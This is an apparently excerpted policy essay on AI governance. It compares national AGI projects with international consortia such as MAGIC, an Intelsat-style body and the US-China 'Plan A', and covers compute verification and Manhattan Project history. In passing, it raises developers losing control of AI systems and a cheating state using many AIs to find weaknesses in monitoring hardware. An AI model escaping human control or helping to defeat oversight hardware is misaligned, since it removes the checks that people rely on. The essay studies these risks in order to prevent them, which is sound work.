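Part of Kreps's argument supports putting governments in charge. Commercial developers lead the field, and their plans can differ from those of their governments. She warns that this could weaken signals between states and cause a crisis that no government intended. A national project would give foreign leaders one authority to negotiate with and hold responsible. It might also stop an ambitious company from releasing a system at a tense moment.

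But her case for speed depends on openness. She assumes that key governments can see how rivals' models perform and how much computing power they use, and she wants states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon. A closely guarded national project would speed up development without that openness. She recognises that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't, so competition may undermine the openness her argument requires.

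Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks speed itself is the danger. In 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to the truth, there is much less time to build the institutions Kreps wants.

Brundage describes several crises that a fast race would make more likely. One is a "flash war", in which automated systems on each side respond to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before anyone can intervene. A state might also attack because it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop hotlines and a shared understanding of deterrence, whereas a breakthrough in AI could change the situation within weeks. Brundage also worries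 about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and about developers losing control of their own systems.

A shorter period of uncertainty is safer only if it is not also more confusing. If the same advances arrive in two years instead of ten, leaders have fewer years in which to make a mistake, but they must understand five times as many changes each year. Kreps's argument would work best for a fast race in which each government could follow the other's progress, but governments are least likely to allow this in a race for supremacy.

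Rendall and colleagues connect this to the three dangers they see in a race: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. Racing could lead governments to automate more military decisions, possibly including those about nuclear weapons, which would leave less time to think in a crisis. It could also worsen tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories, and it would make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on controlling superintelligence.

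Rendall and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Aschenbrenner's hope that the United States could use its lead to impose an international safety regime. For this to work, China would have to refrain from a preventive war while the lead grew, and then either give in to pressure or be defeated with acceptable losses to the United States. They doubt that this would happen. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. A government that announced a national project in order to make its own officials take the danger seriously might therefore alarm foreign officials as well.

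### What would make a project less provocative

Keeping a model's weights secret protects everyone, because a rival that steals them can use them recklessly and a terrorist group could do more harm still. Secrecy about a project's purpose and scale, however, leaves foreign governments to imagine the worst. A government could guard its weights closely while publishing how much computing power the project used, what its models could do and which kinds of research it had ruled out. This disclosure would reassure rivals because the government would be giving up some of its ability to surprise them.

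A rival state has the strongest reason to attack when the leader's advantage seems about to become permanent, because its chance to act is disappearing. It has little reason to attack over a small lead, since it can hope to catch up. Even a lead that eventually becomes too large for anyone to challenge has to pass through the dangerous stage first. Slowing down before that stage would reduce the danger, but only if other governments could see that the project had slowed.

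A project's stated aims could reassure or alarm a rival, though words alone would do little. An open race to AGI is about the most provocative aim a state could announce. Improving cyber defence or studying how to control advanced AI would sound much safer, but the same staff and computers could be used to race to AGI. Foreign officials would have more reason to believe a safer stated aim if the project accepted limits that would hinder a bid for dominance, such as a cap on the size of its training runs.

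Sharing benefits could reduce a rival's fear of losing. Mueller lists transparency and technology-sharing agreements among the rewards that could persuade a rival to leave a project alone rather than attack it. He contrasts them with physical defences, which a state must pay for in advance and which may leave weak points, and with threats of retaliation, which work poorly when a state can't tell who sabotaged it. The winner could break a promise to share the benefits later, just as it could break a promise of restraint, so regular sharing during development would be easier to trust.

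Sharing safety research would be a good way for rival states to begin cooperating. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Methods for controlling AI might be harder to share safely, because some could also help a rival build more capable systems.

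## Proposals for joint international projects and agreed limits

Foreign governments would fear a national project mainly because one state would own whatever it built. Some proposals address this fear by having states build superintelligence together, and others by having them agree not to build it yet. All of them need a way to stop outsiders from building it alone.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), propose a laboratory, run by its member states, that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a US-led consortium modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends a "Plan A" in which American and Chinese companies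 would keep building AI themselves rather than in a joint laboratory, but each government could inspect and halt the other side's work.

| | Who joins | Who owns the models | Who may build outside | What a state that refuses faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state, perhaps led by the US and China | The consortium | Nobody above a computing limit | Export controls on chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment |
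| Intelsat for AGI | The US and eight allies, then others | The consortium | Nobody above a higher limit without its approval | Exclusion from AI-related trade |
| Plan A | The US and China, then others | The companies that train them | Nobody outside inspected data centres | No licence to buy AI chips |

### One laboratory for the world

MAGIC would begin with member states ordering cloud-computing firms to refuse any training run above a set amount of computing. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which was released earlier the same year. The limit would therefore have ruled out new models of a kind already on sale. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue.

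Inside the laboratory, researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and redesign them so that people could understand and limit what they do. They would move to a stronger model only after proving the last one safe. In an open market, such designs would probably lose to ones built faster and with less care. *Taking control* (2023) therefore pairs the laboratory with a worldwide cap on computing power, so that its researchers would not have to compete with other developers.

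The laboratory would check its research before sharing it, even with member states, because a method that makes a small, safe model more capable could make a large one far more dangerous. The scheme resembles the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Hausenloy and colleagues leave open whether states would accept such a laboratory.

Supporters of a joint laboratory often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics centre near Geneva, where countries share machines that few could afford alone. CERN gives each member state one vote, does no military work and publishes its results, but a laboratory building AGI could hardly publish its model weights. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) adds that AGI would probably have mainly commercial rather than scientific uses. CERN also does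 not need to stop others from building colliders, whereas the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would fail if a second laboratory appeared.

### A consortium led by the United States

Intelsat is a closer match because satellites, like AI, had both commercial and strategic value. When Intelsat was founded in 1964, the United States held 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from ever falling below 50.5%. Important decisions also needed the support of other members holding 12.5% of the votes. For some, including budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of disagreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so if those three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

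Forethought explains that the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and settled for the best terms they could get, which included a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40%. By then Intelsat's satellites covered every continent. A rival Soviet network never became large.

Forethought proposes a joint AGI project founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Other states and companies could buy a further 23%, though companies would get no votes. The last 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not trained large models without permission or attacked members. Half of that 10% would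 be divided equally and half in proportion to population.

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what limits to put on its values, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, as could any four of its eight allies together. China could not block one even if it bought the whole 23%.

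Voting rules would not stop the American government from seizing the half of the project's computers located in the United States. As a safeguard, Forethought proposes encrypting the model weights and dividing them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. Leaders of every founding state would also have a switch to shut down the data centres. Forethought is unsure whether the encryption is feasible. A model normally has to be decrypted inside the chips that run it, so the safeguard would depend on hardware that the host government could not tamper with.

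The United States would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips by joining. Its allies also have more bargaining power than they did in 1964, because chip factories have no substitute for the equipment that ASML makes in the Netherlands.

### With or without China

Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, but leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. It thinks a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. But such a project would require more concessions to authoritarian states, and the Security Council could deadlock.

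If China stayed outside the US-led consortium, it would see something much like a larger national project. The consortium would pool the resources of nine rich countries and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise. The safety margin would probably grow, but AGI would also arrive sooner. Forethought accepts the earlier arrival in exchange for more control over when to stop. China would have as much reason as before to speed up or attack.

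Sharing the benefits is supposed to reduce that pressure by lowering what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. But China has about 17% of the world's population, so it would receive only roughly 0.9% of the equity if it stayed out and obeyed the limit. That could still be an enormous sum, but it would do little to reassure a government worried about relative power. The consortium would also promise not to use AI against any country's sovereignty. This promise would be more believable with eight allies holding off switches than if it came from Washington alone.

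If China joined as a full partner, no outsider would be close enough behind to pressure the project to rush, which would improve arms-race stability and the safety margin much more. But the two governments would be sharing their most dangerous technology, and each would have people inside the project who could copy it.

### Agreeing not to build it yet

Countries that would never share a laboratory might still agree not to build certain kinds of AI. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan to avert human extinction from AI, has three phases. Countries would first pass laws and set up institutions strong enough to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They would then build an international system that could survive rivalry between states and rogue developers. Finally, scientists would work out how to measure intelligence and engineer AI that is safe by design. A 20-year ban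 would give a large safety margin, but countries would have to restrain themselves before the system for checking on their rivals was complete.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would limit the size of training runs and prohibit dangerous research while leaving today's applications available. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and enforcement powers could help authoritarian governments.

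William MacAskill asks for much less in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, which Forethought published in January 2026. The United States would commit in advance to pausing development for one month when a panel of experts declared that an intelligence explosion was about to begin. Technical tests and economic data would provide warning signs. During the pause, delegates would draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and the protection of democracy once armies no longer needed human soldiers. Any country that verifiably paused could send delegates, and the delegates could agree to extend the pause.

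A month's delay would do the leader little harm if its lead was longer than that, and politicians may find it easier to respond to a declared emergency than to a gradual trend. But rivals could use the month to try to steal model weights, and the United States might soon be too powerful for any treaty to restrain. MacAskill answers that rivals would have more to gain from the talks than from theft, and that the treaties could include their own means of enforcement, such as moving further development into a joint project. The delay itself would add almost nothing to the safety margin, so its value would depend on what the delegates agreed, and they would have very little time.

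### Plan A, step by step

Plan A would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, the researchers behind it think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, describes the steps:

- In the late 2020s, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They trace existing chips and move nearly all of them into registered data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work.
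- From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same time.
- In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs work on making superintelligence safe, in data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying out a model would take decades.
- Around 2040, if that work has succeeded, people hand AI some control over matters such as nuclear weapons, and development of superintelligence resumes.

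The rising ceiling is similar to the limits that OpenAI's leaders have since proposed to other companies. Under Plan A, however, each government would regulate its own companies and rely on inspections and threats to make the other keep the agreement. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes the threat, called mutually assured compute destruction. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could easily destroy them. The chips would also stop working unless the rival government kept sending them encrypted permission.

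The scenario predicts that China would accept because it is behind and would prefer an enforced tie to defeat. Equality may also make a pause easier to keep because, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is behind has more reason to break one.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Beijing would see itself as losing. It estimates the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots. One of the scenario's authors replied that if China did catch up, Washington would have more reason to want a deal. The essay also objects that Plan A has detailed rules for destroying data centres but none for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, regulators disagree over AI that can learn on the job, and the two presidents shout and threaten until they agree to ban it. The author replied that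 the team would welcome a better procedure, and that even this one would improve on the present. The two governments' new AI dialogue lets them discuss such disputes but has no procedure for settling them.

According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the team's leaders, sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if that happens. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress and would slow down too.

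### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would need to know whether a state was using its declared computers as promised and whether it had any undeclared ones. Chip records help to find undeclared computers. Because few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, auditors could follow each new chip to its data centre. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that, under Plan A, buyers would have to register and get permission before reselling chips.

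Older chips are harder to find. Plan A estimates that sales records and searches could locate 98.5% of them, but the rest could still provide a lot of computing power. The American project that Berg and Ho imagined had the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips. A hidden project with 1.5% of that would have about 400,000, enough for a 100-day training run of 4.5 × 10²⁷ calculations. That is over 200 times what GPT-4 required, and more than four times the 10²⁷ at which Forethought's consortium would require approval. Plan A estimates that a hidden project would still need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, but *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about this and different intuitions within the team.

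Power use can reveal the largest sites, since some data centres need as much electricity as a power plant produces. It would be much less useful for finding those 400,000 chips. At the efficiency Berg and Ho assumed, the chips would draw about 110 megawatts, as much as a single large factory can use, and their owner could divide them among several buildings. An electricity meter also can't show whether a known data centre is training a new model or serving customers.

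Inspectors would have to look inside data centres to verify some agreed limits. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would install special-purpose monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted, where computers could check compliance without exposing private information. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Much of this hardware still has to be built. The unfinished tasks listed in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* include developing equipment that would let existing data centres run models but not train them.

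Inspections can fail if a state tampers with the monitoring equipment, and Forethought worries that a cheat could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could also help monitor agreements, so it might benefit inspectors as well as cheats. Privacy is another difficulty. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that Plan A would give governments physical access to almost everything people ask AI to do. The author who replied said the plan would still work if much more AI use were private, and that surveillance would probably be worse without the plan.

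Whistleblowers can report things no instrument would detect, such as a secret team or an order to falsify records. Kokotajlo's team wants legal protection for them now. But a law can do little for a researcher whose government treats talking to foreign inspectors as treason. There will also be fewer people to speak up as AI takes over research.

All these methods are weakest against better algorithms. Suppose that each year researchers need only a third as much computing as the year before to train an equally good model. After five years, a run at the legal limit of 10²⁷ calculations would produce a model that would have needed 2.4 × 10²⁹ at the start. Hidden chips would become more useful at the same rate.

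Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit as algorithms improve, though it could eventually fall below what ordinary computers can do. Scher and colleagues would prohibit the dangerous research, which would require monitoring people as well as buildings. Under Plan A, companies would have to publish their new algorithms, and governments would then decide which were too dangerous to use. Publication would keep any company from gaining a secret lead, but a hidden project could use the published methods that governments had banned.

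### The danger of a late defection

The longer Plan A lasts, the more dangerous cheating becomes. Its pause applies to software, while companies keep building data centres. Forethought calculates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

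A government that caught its rival cheating might have only hours to act, and fear of retaliation might deter it from acting, as it deters nuclear attack. Suppose China discovered a secret American project in 2040. If it destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. Each side would be left with the chips it had kept in storage, and China's computing power would fall from about half that of the United States to about a tenth. China would also lose most of its factories and robots, which the plan makes as easy to destroy as the data centres. It might do better to start racing too.

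Friedman warns in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a state might instead strike too readily. If each side's data centres are easy to destroy, a false alarm could tempt either side to attack before losing its own. Plan A could therefore start with good arms-race stability and a safety margin of about a decade but end with much worse crisis stability than today.

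To make the threat more believable, Forethought considers programming AI systems to bomb a cheat's data centres without waiting for human approval, but this would make a false alarm much more dangerous. Forethought would rather begin by stopping the construction of chip factories and data centres and letting AI improve slowly through better software, which would leave less computing power for a cheat to exploit. The drawbacks are that software leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware, and that the resulting models may reason in ways people cannot read. But governments could add chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy chips they already had. Forethought remains sympathetic to Plan A despite these objections.

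### Monopoly, delay and theft

Like a national project, a joint one would have no competitor to expose its mistakes. Even researchers in MAGIC's member states might not see its most important work. Forethought hopes that coalition members would check each other, since each would fear domination by the rest, and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. That hope is reasonable while the members disagree, but these checks would not protect outsiders if all the members benefited from excluding them. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* instead proposes one or more private companies with shareholders worldwide, operating under government rules. Wide ownership would share the profits without requiring a single laboratory, but it would not by itself stop the companies from racing. Plan A would also keep several developers, and its rules on publishing research would let outsiders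 look for errors.

Joint decisions can be slow. Intelsat shows that allies can found an organisation in two years if they start with a small group and leave the hardest questions for later, and its members made most of their decisions unanimously. But its rules would be too slow for an intelligence explosion. If AI progress ran at ten times its normal pace, 20 months' worth of normal progress would happen during a 60-day wait to overcome an objection. Partly for this reason, Forethought's proposal would let the United States decide most questions alone, although its allies would have little say over anything that did not count as a major decision.

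Every additional member also adds people who could steal the models. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many states join the ban but allow only a few carefully vetted scientists to do the most sensitive research. The founding members in Forethought's proposal include the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence, which should make trust easier. Neither solution would work as well if China were a partner, because its government would probably not accept a ban on its own developers without access to what the laboratory had learned.

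## What past arms races and the Manhattan Project show

From 1942 to 1946, the United States ran the Manhattan Project, a national effort to build a decisive weapon, the atomic bomb, before a rival could. As the project ended, the United States offered to put the bomb under international control, but the talks failed. This history is the closest thing to a test of the arguments for a superintelligence project, although a single case can't settle them.

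### The race against Germany

The Manhattan Project began because physicists who had fled Europe, among them Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) finds in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that this fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942. That June Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no access to intelligence about German work. He assumed that German scientists were as good as American ones, and his conclusion supported the faster American programme he already wanted.

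The assumption was reasonable but led to the wrong conclusion. Around the time the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare, and kept only a modest reactor research programme.

The Manhattan Project was little more than theory in late 1942, but it had 125,310 workers in June 1944. Many workers quit or lost their jobs, so the total number who worked on the bomb before the war ended was much higher. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates it at about half a million. The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of US spending on the war.

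The Allies learned more about the German bomb programme as spending on the Manhattan Project rose. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy at a German scientific publisher, had concluded that the programme was making no real progress. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team that followed Allied troops to seize laboratories and papers, reached the same conclusion from documents it found in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific head, later called this evidence "irrefutable", according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, though at the time he still wanted confirmation. The spending figures below come from an official history, as posted in a reader's comment under Wellerstein's article on the workforce.

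| End of | What the Allies had learned about Germany | Spent so far, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| December 1942 | Almost nothing, and many scientists feared it was ahead | 16 |
| December 1943 | British intelligence thought its programme was going nowhere | 361 |
| November 1944 | Alsos found that it had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon | 1,226 |
| August 1945 | It had surrendered, and Alsos had seized its laboratories | 1,755 |

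About four fifths of the Manhattan Project's spending up to August 1945 came after the British had reached their conclusion, and 30% came after Alsos had reached its own.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote in response to the British in January 1944 that he could not disregard a German bomb until somebody had explained away the reports that Germany had enough uranium and that its scientists had taken an early interest. This was prudent in wartime, but it is close to asking for proof that something does not exist. As Wellerstein observes, a German bomb was so unacceptable that the possibility of one could justify nearly anything. Officials who applied Groves's standard to a rival's superintelligence programme would rarely find a reason to slow down.

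### Why the work went on

By June 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was telling congressmen that the country "had been" in a serious race with Germany. The Manhattan Project was then near its peak size, and its purpose was shifting from deterring Germany to attacking Japan, which was not close to having a bomb.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was the only scientist there who left. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote forty years later, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. When it became clear late that year that Germany had given up its bomb project, Rotblat asked to go home. Wellerstein notes that a biographer has found other reasons for his departure too.

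Rotblat also asked his colleagues why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought that most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Curiosity and ambition would have kept a project going even without an enemy. The project outlasted its original justification, but the war with Japan was a real reason to continue, and officials had adopted it before the first one had fully disappeared.

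Rotblat's departure did not start an argument at Los Alamos because the intelligence chief there forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

On 11 June 1945, a group of scientists in Chicago objected in writing to dropping the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) said that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason to build the bomb so fast. They argued that other countries would be unlikely to trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon, used it, and then asked everyone to renounce it. They suggested demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They also rejected the argument that it should be used because Congress and the public would expect a return on so much money.

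By then the project had spent more than 90 percent of what it would spend by August. The Interim Committee, which advised President Harry Truman on the bomb, had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use it against Japan without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The committee met again on 21 June and saw no alternative to using the bomb. The scientists' report angered officials enough that they inked out sentences in every copy.

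### How long the American lead lasted

Franck and colleagues predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States did. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that senior science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had also told the government in 1944 that others could catch up within four years.

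Groves expected the American atomic monopoly to last much longer than it did. He doubted that the Soviet Union could extract enough uranium from its poor ores, and in 1948 he compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. Houghton, in a dissertation on atomic intelligence, finds that the first Soviet atomic test came almost four years sooner than American national security experts had expected.

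Within one decade, American officials overestimated Germany's nuclear programme and underestimated the Soviet Union's. Both mistakes strengthened the case for building more bombs. Germany seemed to be ahead, which was a reason to hurry. When the Soviet Union seemed far behind, staying in the race looked safe and major concessions to end it looked unnecessary.

Espionage helped the Soviet Union catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project's British team, had supplied details of the American process, which Stalin decided to copy. The Soviet programme also learned from the Smyth Report, an account of the project that the American government published in 1945. The historian David Holloway has estimated that without spies, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. On that estimate, perfect security would have usefully extended the American monopoly, but only by two or three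 years.

The United States gained little from its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped it would help in negotiations with Moscow, but by the end of 1945 he had found that it did not and adopted a plan for sharing control instead. This counts against Aschenbrenner's hope that a country could use a lead in superintelligence to impose rules on everyone else. Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would be useful for much more than bombing cities, and that the United States had very few bombs at first.

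### The plan for international control

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department forwarded a plan by David Lilienthal, J. Robert Oppenheimer and three other consultants. The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspections alone could not keep national atomic programmes peaceful. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, refine it and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could operate power plants on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into weapons.

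The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no single state would be left with most of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its plants, materials and bombs in phases once the authority existed. The report left out punishments to avoid implying distrust of the Soviet Union.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch, he said, was asking the Soviets to reveal both before the United States gave up anything.

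Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months, and only afterwards discuss how to check compliance. The veto would remain. On 31 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposal by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the proposal could not take effect over a Soviet veto in the Security Council.

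The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse. Inspectors could have located its atomic facilities for an American attack, and stopping work would have preserved the American monopoly. In August 1945, Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to follow its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside", according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Washington never considered concessions on the plan as a whole, because it was bringing its troops home from Europe and relied on the bomb to make up for their absence.

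The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin agreed two days later. Molotov was worried that the Americans were exploiting the lack of inspections in the Soviet position, so the concession may have been for show. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

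Historians still disagree about why Baruch made his changes. Some think he intended them as propaganda, others that he wanted to protect American security or private mining companies. They also disagree about how much the discovery of Soviet spies damaged American trust, and one has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors would have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks had so many reasons to fail that better diplomacy would probably not have saved them. Soviet leaders would have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to their state's existence. Zaidi and Dafoe add that much less is known about Soviet decisions than American ones.

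They list equal military power among the changes that might have made a deal possible, because it would have made a fair exchange easier to find. In 1946 only one side had atomic bombs, so every possible first step favoured somebody. A national project that aimed to build a large lead in AI before negotiating would recreate that difficulty. The United States and China could agree more easily on the order of concessions while they had similar things to give up.

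### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about missile production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". In fact, America had more missiles than the Soviet Union. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

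The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Khrushchev's bluff hurt him as well. He sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had so few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, which led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. A government that exaggerates its progress in AI to attract investors or impress a rival could provoke a similar buildup.

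### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union co-sponsored the treaty, but within about two years of signing it, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes that hid weapons work behind research on vaccines and pesticides. The whole weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people.

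Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The first detailed inside account came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. A large, illegal effort had therefore stayed mostly hidden for some fifteen years. Ken Alibek, another senior scientist who left, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too, although the United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969.

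This is strong evidence against relying on promises, and it shows how well civilian work can conceal military work when both use the same equipment. It is weaker evidence against AI agreements that include inspections. The United States could tolerate being deceived about germ weapons because its nuclear forces still deterred an attack, but it might have no such protection against a secret superintelligence.

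### Whether arms races lead to war

The statistical link between arms races and war is weaker than it first appeared. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with only 3 of the other 71. But Wallace had split the two world wars into many separate disputes between pairs of countries, which exaggerated the link. Paul Diehl recounted in 1983 with a different measure of arms races. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up on both sides ended in war, and that ten of the thirteen wars in his data had no such build-up before them.

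Susan Sample later reworked the data and found that mutual build-ups made disputes more likely to escalate before the Second World War, but she did not find the same effect in the nuclear age. Cause is hard to establish in any of these studies because states arm when they expect to fight, so an arms race may come before a war without causing it. The Anglo-German naval race is the standard example of a race that ended in war, but Germany had turned its attention back to its army by about 1912, two years before the war began.

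Samuel Huntington argued in 1958 that races to build more of the same weapon are more likely to end in war than races to invent better ones, because each invention makes older weapons less important and gives a state that has fallen behind a new chance to catch up. The AI race looks like a race to invent, which is encouraging unless AI speeds up its own development and the leader reaches every new invention first.

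Charles Glaser, another political scientist, accepts that many arms races waste money, sour relations and make war more likely, but he thinks racing can still be the best choice when attacking is easier than defending, when a declining state faces a rising one, or when new technology makes the leader's existing weapons obsolete. Advocates of a national AI project believe that something like all three is true now. The two sides should therefore be arguing about whether these conditions hold.

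### How far the comparison holds

American officials like to compare AI to nuclear weapons. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy, though she finds one useful. Just as an American president can order a nuclear attack alone, the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that eventually harms millions of people. But a warhead does its damage within the hour, whereas the harm from a released model comes later, as other people put it to malicious use, and the Manhattan Project involved nothing like a public release.

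The historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues in a *Financial Times* column that the decisive difference between AI and the Manhattan Project is private ownership, because the leading figures in AI are business people with enormous conflicts of interest. In a newsletter, *Against historic normalization*, he repeats a colleague's observation that ending the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. If Rotblat's colleagues found it hard to stop when only their curiosity and careers were at stake, a company with lenders and shareholders should find it harder. A national project would put officials in charge, but investors would still want their money back.

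Commercial use also makes the 1946 remedy much harder to copy. The Atomic Development Authority would have taken over a handful of plants whose economic value was still unclear. Its equivalent for AI would have to take over, or at least restrict, an industry that already has customers worldwide. But AI research is much more public than atomic research was. As long as companies keep releasing their best models, a government has less excuse for a mistake like the one Compton made about Germany.

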